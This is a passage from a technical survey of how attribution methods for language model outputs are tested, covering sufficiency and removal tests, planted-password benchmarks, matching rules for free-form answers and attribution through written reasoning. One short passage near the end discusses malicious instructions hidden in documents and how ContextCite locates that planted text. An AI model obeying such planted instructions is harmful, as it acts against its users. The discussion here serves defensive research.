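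The answerability test doesn't fit this scheme because it uses a judge's answer, and the scheme requires the explained model's score. Nguyen similarly requires a faithfulness test for generative models to alter the features that the explanation covers and then remeasure the quantity that the explanation claims to account for. Both accounts support treating answerability as a measure of plausibility. On that reading, a conflict between answerability and the faithfulness score isn't evidence that either test is wrong.

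### Should the intended use decide?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is faithful if it describes the model accurately, but a set of highlighted words is ambiguous. It could mean that the answer depends on those words or that those words are enough for the answer. Removing the words tests the first claim, and keeping only those words tests the second. On this view, how people will use the explanation has to determine which claim it makes, and therefore which test is appropriate.

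The main example is the notice of the principal reasons that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among the factors that produce it. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor named in the notice.

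This is a serious fault if the notice is meant to help applicants find errors or improve their chances, but the Shapley choice is easier to defend if the notice is meant to divide responsibility for the refusal. The purpose of the notice therefore narrows the choice of test, though it doesn't always settle it. Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should use individual effects instead of Shapley values. When either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so individual effects would give both a score of zero, just as occlusion does with redundant evidence.

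The same reasoning applies to prompts. A developer who wants to shorten a prompt needs a sufficiency test, because it measures whether the remaining words are enough. If the goal is instead to stop a customer's name from affecting an answer, a removal test is more suitable because it measures what changes when the name is gone. Adding the two scores together isn't much use for either purpose. On Gemma 2 9B, NOISER's scores were no better than random for choosing what to keep, but the combined score doesn't show this.

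One danger is that a researcher with a new attribution method can always find a purpose that suits whichever test the method does best on. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting each test together with its justification. Choosing the test and publishing the reason before seeing the results would be safer still.

### Disagreement as a sign of unreliable tests

Some researchers are more pessimistic. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, wrote in 2025 that some faithfulness measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Tomsett and colleagues had earlier applied reliability checks from psychology to tests of image explanations and found that the tests did not measure the same thing.

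The two views are compatible, because a test can be unreliable and also measure something different from another test. Repeating a test can help separate the two problems. If a ranking changes when the tester draws new random masks or a new sample of prompts, the test is too noisy to support that ranking, whatever it is meant to measure. If two tests each give a stable ranking but still disagree, they probably measure different things. However, a stable ranking can still be biased. Soft masks favour methods with larger scores every time, so repeating the test would reproduce the error.

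Shanklin and colleagues accept that reliability matters but consider it a separate question from whether a test measures the right thing. The two questions are separate, but a tester has to answer both, and a test's intended use does not justify noisy or biased measurement.

### Tests with planted evidence

Another way to resolve a disagreement is to build prompts in which the relevant text is known in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven attribution methods this way in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*. They hid a sentence such as "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'" in a long, unrelated text. They invented these facts so that the model couldn't recall the password from its training. The prompt began with general instructions and ended by asking for the password. They used only cases that the model answered correctly, then scored every token by its importance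 to the answer, "Yin" in this example.

Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total attribution score that falls on the instructions, the hidden sentence and the final question. The table gives hit ratios in percent for six of the seven methods; the seventh, attention rollout, appears only in a chart. TDD uses the model's predicted token distributions, TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from combinations of tokens, and AT2 fits a linear formula to attention weights. ABO, Zhang and colleagues' own method, searches for a small boost in attention to each token that makes the answer more likely.

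| Method | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama 2 7B, 4,000 tokens | DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Input×Gradient | 12.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 | 15.4 |

Even in the shorter prompts, all the existing methods put more than three-quarters of the score on text that was supposed to be irrelevant. At 4,000 tokens, Input×Gradient did worse than a rule that gives every token the same score.

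Part of the fall in hit ratio with prompt length, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a collapse in accuracy, occurs because longer prompts contain more irrelevant tokens, whose small scores add up. AT2 gave the average relevant token 3.3 times the score of the average irrelevant one at 1,000 tokens and 3.7 times at 4,000, so it distinguished relevant tokens slightly better even though its hit ratio fell by two-thirds. Input×Gradient became worse at distinguishing them, with its ratio of average scores falling from 1.7 to 0.9.

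Like the answerability score, the hit ratio depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. ABO has an advantage on the hit ratio because it includes a penalty that lowers the scores of unhelpful tokens. But ABO also did best in a test that used only the ranking. Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 95 percent of the tokens from long question-answering prompts. Using the remaining 5 percent, Qwen3 14B answered 51.2 percent of the questions correctly with ABO's ranking, 36.2 percent with AT2's and 34.1 percent with AtMan's.

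The lower-ranked methods changed order between the tests. TDD had usually beaten gradient norm and Input×Gradient on the hidden-sentence test, but it fell below both in the removal test on all three models. On Qwen3 14B, TDD scored 9.1 percent, compared with 10.1 percent for gradient norm and 9.8 percent for Input×Gradient.

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' distractor test on the country-and-capital prompts, in which NOISER ranked first, also uses planted evidence and depends on score sizes in the same way. It counts only the traveller's dream as irrelevant, so methods aren't penalised for attributing importance to much other irrelevant text in the prompt, such as the traveller changing money and falling asleep.

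### What planted evidence can establish

The strongest conclusion a hidden-password test can support is that a method is wrong. "Yin" appears only in the hidden sentence, and the model can't know the password from elsewhere, so an attribution method that ranks that word near the bottom has made a mistake.

A score on the surrounding text is weaker evidence of a mistake. Zhang and colleagues assume that the distractors have no causal influence on the answer, but a model may use text that a person judges irrelevant. They found that methods often gave high scores to punctuation and common words such as "the". These may be errors, or the model may use some of those tokens to keep track of where it is in the text. When Zhang and colleagues hid three contradictory passwords in a prompt, the models consistently chose the first, so the answer depended on position as well as content.

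The results on the country-and-capital prompts are a more direct reason for doubt. In Vafa and colleagues' greedy search, 57 percent of the sets included at least one distractor token. The search chose tokens because they raised the probability of the answer, so those distractors had some effect, at least when part of the prompt was missing.

Testers can check the assumption by replacing the distractor with other text of the same length and measuring the probability of the answer again. If the probability barely changes across many replacements, the distractor's particular words probably don't affect it. If the probability falls, for example from 0.95 to 0.70, some of the distractor's attribution score was probably justified.

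A high hit ratio can also be misleading because the general instructions count as relevant. A method that put its whole score on "You are a helpful AI chat bot" would have a perfect hit ratio without giving any weight to the password. It would be better to report the score on the hidden sentence separately. Even then, a good result would apply mainly to tasks where the model finds and copies a fact. Bastings and colleagues' inserted tokens gave a stronger guarantee, but only for specially trained models.

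### Keeping and removing tokens in the same study

Several papers from 2026 test the same token rankings both by keeping the top tokens and by removing them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* does this on Llama 3.1 8B for nine methods, including its own, LTP. Each score summarises the probability of the correct next token over different numbers of kept or removed tokens. The table shows the scores for six of the methods on the Known facts prompts and on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages.

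| Method | Known facts, top tokens removed (lower is better) | Known facts, only top tokens kept (higher is better) | SQuAD, removed | SQuAD, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 5.8 | 33.9 | 17.7 | 92.5 |
| Mean attention | 6.6 | 25.8 | 17.1 | 89.5 |
| Last-layer attention | 5.3 | 24.8 | 22.0 | 82.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.9 | 24.5 | 17.9 | 79.5 |
| Input×Gradient | 12.6 | 21.3 | 34.1 | 63.2 |
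| Attention rollout | 13.3 | 15.7 | 40.6 | 69.4 |
| Random | 14.2 | 22.8 | 50.6 | 52.4 |

The best method depends on the test, with an attention method best for removal on both datasets and LTP best for keeping. But the overall rankings of the nine methods are similar, with a correlation between tests of about 0.9 on each dataset. The correlation is only about 0.55 on film reviews, where evidence is spread over many words. Attention rollout ranks second on these reviews when the model receives the top tokens, but does slightly worse than random when they are removed.

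Trinh and colleagues found a sharper disagreement with whole passages. Their two measures use the accuracy of the model's answers:

utility = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

removal impact = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top passages) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

With Llama 3 8B and the top two passages, TokenShapley had the highest utility of four methods (0.59) but the lowest removal impact (0.19). High utility with low removal impact means the chosen passages are enough, but the others can replace them. The opposite result means the chosen passages are needed but not enough. Most of the published values are close to multiples of one-eighth, which suggests they come from small differences in accuracy, so only large gaps deserve much weight.

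*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares six methods on infidelity, deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It uses only seven prompts, which is too few to establish a general ranking.

The tests agree closely in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, which casts some doubt on the faithfulness results for NOISER. Both studies use the Known facts prompts, but in the NOISER results the correlation between sufficiency and comprehensiveness is about −0.2. Last-layer attention is the best method for removal in one study and the worst on comprehensiveness in the other. The studies use different models and mostly different methods, so there are several possible explanations.

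Soft masks are a likely cause of the disagreement, because a method with small scores removes little text and so appears to have missed the important words. Last-layer attention did much better on comprehensiveness once Huang and Chan equalised the amount of text removed. A tester could check how much of NOISER's lead would be left by removing the same number of top-ranked words for NOISER and for occlusion, then running the explained model on the remaining text.

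## How can the test be applied to long prompts and free-form answers?

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues designed the answerability test for short factual prompts with one-word answers. A prompt about a contract may be several thousand tokens long, and its answer several sentences. The judge then has no single word to match, and keeping half of the tokens leaves far more text than it needs. The minimum top-k% procedure also removes only one token per judge call, so a 2,000-token prompt could take 2,000 calls.

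### Deciding whether an answer is still the original one

Suppose a model reads a long council report and answers, "The bridge closed in March because of flood damage." The judge receives part of the report and might respond in three ways:

- **Paraphrase:** "Flooding damaged the bridge, so it shut in March."
- **Partly correct:** "The bridge closed in March."
- **Negated:** "The bridge did not close in March, despite flood damage."

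The table shows how each answer would probably fare under different matching rules.

| Matching rule | Paraphrase | Partly correct | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | no match | no match | no match |
| Any of the judge's top five answers | rarely a match | rarely a match | rarely a match |
| New answer entails the original | match | no match | no match |
| Similarity of embeddings | high | high | often high |
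| Share of the original's facts | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Allowing five guesses helps when the answer is the name of a sport, but a sentence can be worded in too many ways for five guesses to cover. Scoring guesses by their similarity to the original answer allows for paraphrases, but a negation may also score well because it shares most of the original's words.

Entailment handles all three answers sensibly, but whether the partly correct answer passes depends on the direction of the check. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the new text entails the original sentence, so the partly correct answer fails. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) checks by default whether the original entails the new text, so the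 partly correct answer passes because it adds nothing to the original. It also offers the other direction as an option.

Free-form answers can get partial credit if they are scored fact by fact. *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark of long answers to questions about images, breaks a reference answer into single facts and gives each one 1, 0.5 or 0 points depending on how fully the answer being scored covers it. A retention test could score answers the same way, using the original answer as the reference.

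Scoring the probability of the original response doesn't require a new answer. The tester feeds the original words to the reading model and records the probability of each, given the kept text and the words before it. This gives a fine-grained score, but it can penalise a paraphrase more than a reversal. Suppose the bridge sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 on the full prompt. If the kept text makes the paraphrase more likely than the original wording, every token might fall to 0.5, for a geometric mean of 0.50. If the kept text makes the opposite answer more likely, "closed" might fall to 0.01 while the other nine tokens stay at 0.9, because the model computes them with "closed" already in place. The geometric mean is then 0.57, higher than for the paraphrase.

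### How the choice of rule affects attribution

Attribution methods have the same problem as the tests because they also require a numerical output. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns output text into a number. Their system, MExGen, can use the average log-probability of the original response. For models that return only text, it can instead use several measures of similarity between the original response and the response to the altered prompt. One of these is BERTScore, which compares the two responses using their token embeddings.

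The choice of scalarizer changes which parts of the input look important. For news summaries by a small model, the rankings from BERTScore and another text-only scalarizer had an average correlation of 0.75. Rankings from log-probability clearly differed from those of all the text-only scalarizers. In two of the three evaluations shown, explanations generally did best when evaluated with the same scalarizer that produced them. Comparisons of attribution methods should therefore include a matching rule that none of the methods used.

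Log-probability did well whichever scalarizer was used to evaluate the result, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend it when a model's probabilities are available. But in their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, significantly more thought the BERTScore explanations better reflected how the model had produced its summary. The researchers point out that the survey measured perception, so it is evidence about plausibility.

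### Keeping sentences instead of tokens

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores whole sentences of the supplied text. It also splits the response into sentences and explains each one separately. Like LIME, it fits a linear formula to the effects of random deletions, but it gives most sentences a score of zero. In one example, 32 copies with random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

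They evaluate the scores by removing the k highest-scored sentences:

top-k drop = log p(response | full text) − log p(response | text without the top k sentences)

A drop of 0.69 means the response has become half as likely. On news summaries and two kinds of question answering, ContextCite generally matched or beat attention, gradients, semantic similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, a smaller model.

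This is a comprehensiveness test. A retention test would instead give the reader only the top k sentences, starting with one and adding more until the answer returns. The Wikipedia articles in one of the datasets average 166 sentences, so this takes at most about 166 calls for an article of average length, and probably far fewer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that for 95 percent of the statements they examined in news summaries, there were at most 11 sentences whose individual removal at least halved or doubled the statement's probability. For questions about Wikipedia articles, the figure was six. These counts may be too low where the text repeats its evidence.

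Scoring sentences can also be slow, because removing them one at a time takes a model run for each. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) scores paragraphs first, then only the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs. This is reasonable if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and the two had a correlation of 0.97 on one dataset. Combining this shortcut with smaller stand-in models and reuse of earlier computation made scoring more than 300 times faster in some settings.

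Sentences are ordinary text, so they also reduce the problem of out-of-distribution fragments. But "He resigned the next day" is of little use without the sentence that names him. When a text contains several documents, *ContextCite* keeps a document's title whenever it keeps any of its sentences, which helps supply missing context. Sentences also vary in length, so a tester should report the number of tokens kept as well as the number of sentences. If a 60-word sentence containing three facts passes the test, the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

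### Generative sufficiency

Rezaee and colleagues adapt sufficiency and comprehensiveness to free-form answers by having the explained model generate another response. Let y be the response sentence to be explained and F a matching function that gives closer matches higher values.

generative sufficiency = F(new response to the selected prompt sentences, y)

generative comprehensiveness = F(new response to the remaining prompt sentences, y)

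faithfulness gap = generative sufficiency − generative comprehensiveness

Lower comprehensiveness is better here, the opposite of ERASER's scale, because the formula measures how much of the answer survives the removal.

In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrote biographies from lists of one-fact sentences, which were made from tables of biographical data. The paper's own attribution method, ESCI, trains a network to recognise which prompt and response sentences belong together. This network, called an energy-based model, gives lower values to better matches. It is then used to train a second network, which selects the important prompt sentences. Training takes 20,000 calls to the model being explained, but explaining a new response takes none. The paper's text-only version of LIME needs 1,000 calls per prompt, so ESCI needs fewer calls in total beyond 20 prompts.

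The table shows the faithfulness gap for Llama under three matching rules. The probability rule is rescaled so that an empty prompt gives 0 and the full prompt gives 1. String matching selects the facts whose wording resembles the response.

| Method | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Probability of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, text-only version | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
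| Llama's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching ranks fourth under entailment and first under probability. Like the keyword baselines for a judge, it ignores how the model produced the response. Its first place under probability suggests that a method can score well under this rule by finding text that the model could copy. ESCI beats string matching only under entailment, and the text-only LIME beats ESCI under all three rules.

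Entailment models normally choose between "entails", "contradicts" and "neutral". Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as their gold standard but drop "neutral", which is a flaw because it inflates the probability of entailment for partly correct answers. Suppose the partly correct answer about the bridge gets raw scores of 1 for entailment, 4 for neutral and −2 for contradiction. With all three options, the probability of entailment is 5 percent. Without "neutral", it is e¹/(e¹ + e⁻²), or 95 percent, although the answer never mentions a flood.

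The results for Gemma suggest that this matters in practice. For methods with access to the model's internals, Rezaee and colleagues keep every sentence with a positive score. Attention weights are normally all positive, so this rule probably keeps the whole prompt and leaves no sentences for the comprehensiveness test. Both attention methods still have a comprehensiveness of 0.859. If the model received no facts in that test, the entailment score barely depends on whether the prompt contains them.

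The gap also depends on how many sentences a method selects. The random selections are sparse, so removing them probably leaves most of the facts in the text. A negative gap is then likely even if the selected sentences are no worse than average. As with soft perturbation, a fair comparison requires equal amounts of text.

### When a shorter prompt gives a better answer

Keeping only the top-ranked text can improve a model's answers. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) tested this with AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head by predicting the effects of removing text. The test used HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from two passages and most of the other passages are distractions. Giving the model only the passages that AT2 ranked highest improved its answers, and by more than ranking them by average attention or by a ContextCite-style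 method that used 32 altered copies of the prompt. Computing AT2's scores took less time than running the model once on the prompt.

*ContextCite* shows how the benefit depends on the amount of text kept. The measure is F1, the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

| Sentences kept, HotpotQA | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in F1 | −1.3% | +2.7% | +3.1% | +1.3% | 0.0% |

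One sentence is too few for questions that combine two facts, and by 16 sentences the distractions have probably returned.

These experiments measure whether the model answers correctly, whereas a retention test measures whether it keeps its original answer, right or wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, then answers them all again using only a few sentences selected by each of two attribution methods.

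| | Right answers preserved (of 60) | Wrong answers preserved (of 40) | Wrong answers corrected | All original answers preserved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 59 | 38 | 1 | 97% | 60% |
| Method B | 57 | 22 | 10 | 79% | 67% |

Method A is better for a developer who wants to know why the model made its mistakes, because it keeps the text that misled the model, while Method B is better for a company that wants accurate answers. The gains from AT2 therefore show that its scores identify useful passages, but not that they explain the model's errors.

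The conflict is sharpest when someone has hidden a malicious instruction in a document. In tests of such attacks, *ContextCite* ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time. That attribution is correct, and keeping the top-ranked text would preserve the original answer. But it would also preserve the attack, so the developer should remove that text.

### When the reasoning already contains the answer

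Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a match report mentions field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards, and a user asks for the shortest. The model writes "The field goals were 27, 21 and 25 yards, so the shortest was 21" and then answers "21 yards". If the reasoning counts as input, an attribution method can put nearly all the score on "the shortest was 21". A judge that receives those words will answer correctly, but this doesn't show how the model used the match report.

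*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), which introduces the FlashTrace method, reports that existing tools tend to attribute answers to a model's intermediate reasoning instead of the original input. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that reason about images. The same thing can happen without a separate reasoning stage, because later sentences of a long answer often follow from earlier ones. *CiteEval* (2025), a method for grading citations, therefore separates answer sentences that draw on the supplied passages from those that follow from the response itself or come from the model's own knowledge.

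Testers can still score reasoning steps if they want to know which of them led to the conclusion. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* calls this thought attribution. But to learn which parts of the prompt mattered, testers should give the judge only prompt text and let it do its own reasoning. The attribution method must then rank the prompt sentences correctly, including those that affected the answer only through the reasoning.

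Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace this indirect influence with a framework called CAGE:

1. An existing attribution method scores how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether from the prompt or the response.
2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each generated sentence's scores add up to 1.
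3. CAGE passes the share that belongs to a generated sentence back to the sentences it depended on, until only prompt sentences have a share.

Suppose the reasoning sentence depends 80 percent on the match report and 20 percent on the question. The answer depends 70 percent on the reasoning, 10 percent on the report directly and 20 percent on the question directly.

| Prompt part | Direct influence | Influence through the reasoning | Total |
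|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | 0.10 | 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Question | 0.20 | 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 | 0.34 |

With direct influence alone, the question looks twice as important as the report. Tracing the influence back reverses the order.

Walker and Ewetz compared five attribution methods with and without CAGE, on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In the first test, they inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems and measured the share of original sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the score. CAGE raised this measure in 17 of 20 comparisons, and by 40 percent on average over all 20. For one perturbation method on Llama 3 8B, it rose from 0.26 to 0.44.

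That test assumes that the model uses every original sentence about equally, which nobody has established. The distractors are also easy to recognise. The second test avoids both problems by removing prompt sentences in ranked order and measuring how quickly the original response's probability falls. Walker and Ewetz ran it on the arithmetic problems, on questions that combine several facts, and on a task of repeating some of the claims in a list. CAGE improved all 80 results in their main comparison, by 16 percent on average for the arithmetic and 11 percent for the other two tasks. The smallest improvements were around 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the consistency of the improvements is stronger evidence than any single result.

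CAGE discards negative scores because they make the calculation unstable, so it can't show that a sentence counted against the answer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps them. It replaces the chosen prompt tokens with end-of-sequence tokens, measures how much less probable the stored reasoning and answer become, and divides the difference among the tokens. Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer is important because the answer can stay likely once the reasoning has stated it. In the field-goal example, "21 yards" stays likely without the match report for this reason, but the three distances in the reasoning become much less likely.

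One test comparing DeltaTrace with FlashTrace is close to a retention test for long prompts. It plants facts among distracting text and measures the share of the planted text that appears in the top 10 percent of tokens. On Qwen3 8B, DeltaTrace recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the planted text than FlashTrace, depending on the task. DeltaTrace also did better on 10 of 13 tasks when the tokens were removed in ranked order. FlashTrace did better on the other three, which ask for two, four or eight separately labelled facts, but DeltaTrace did better on the three that ask for several values under one label.

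All of this assumes that the written reasoning affected the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which studies reasoning that may have no such effect, computes attributions for most of its models only where the full reasoning does better than no reasoning. A tester can similarly ask the model to answer without reasoning. If it gives the same answer just as confidently, the answer may not have depended on the reasoning, and influence traced through it could be misleading.
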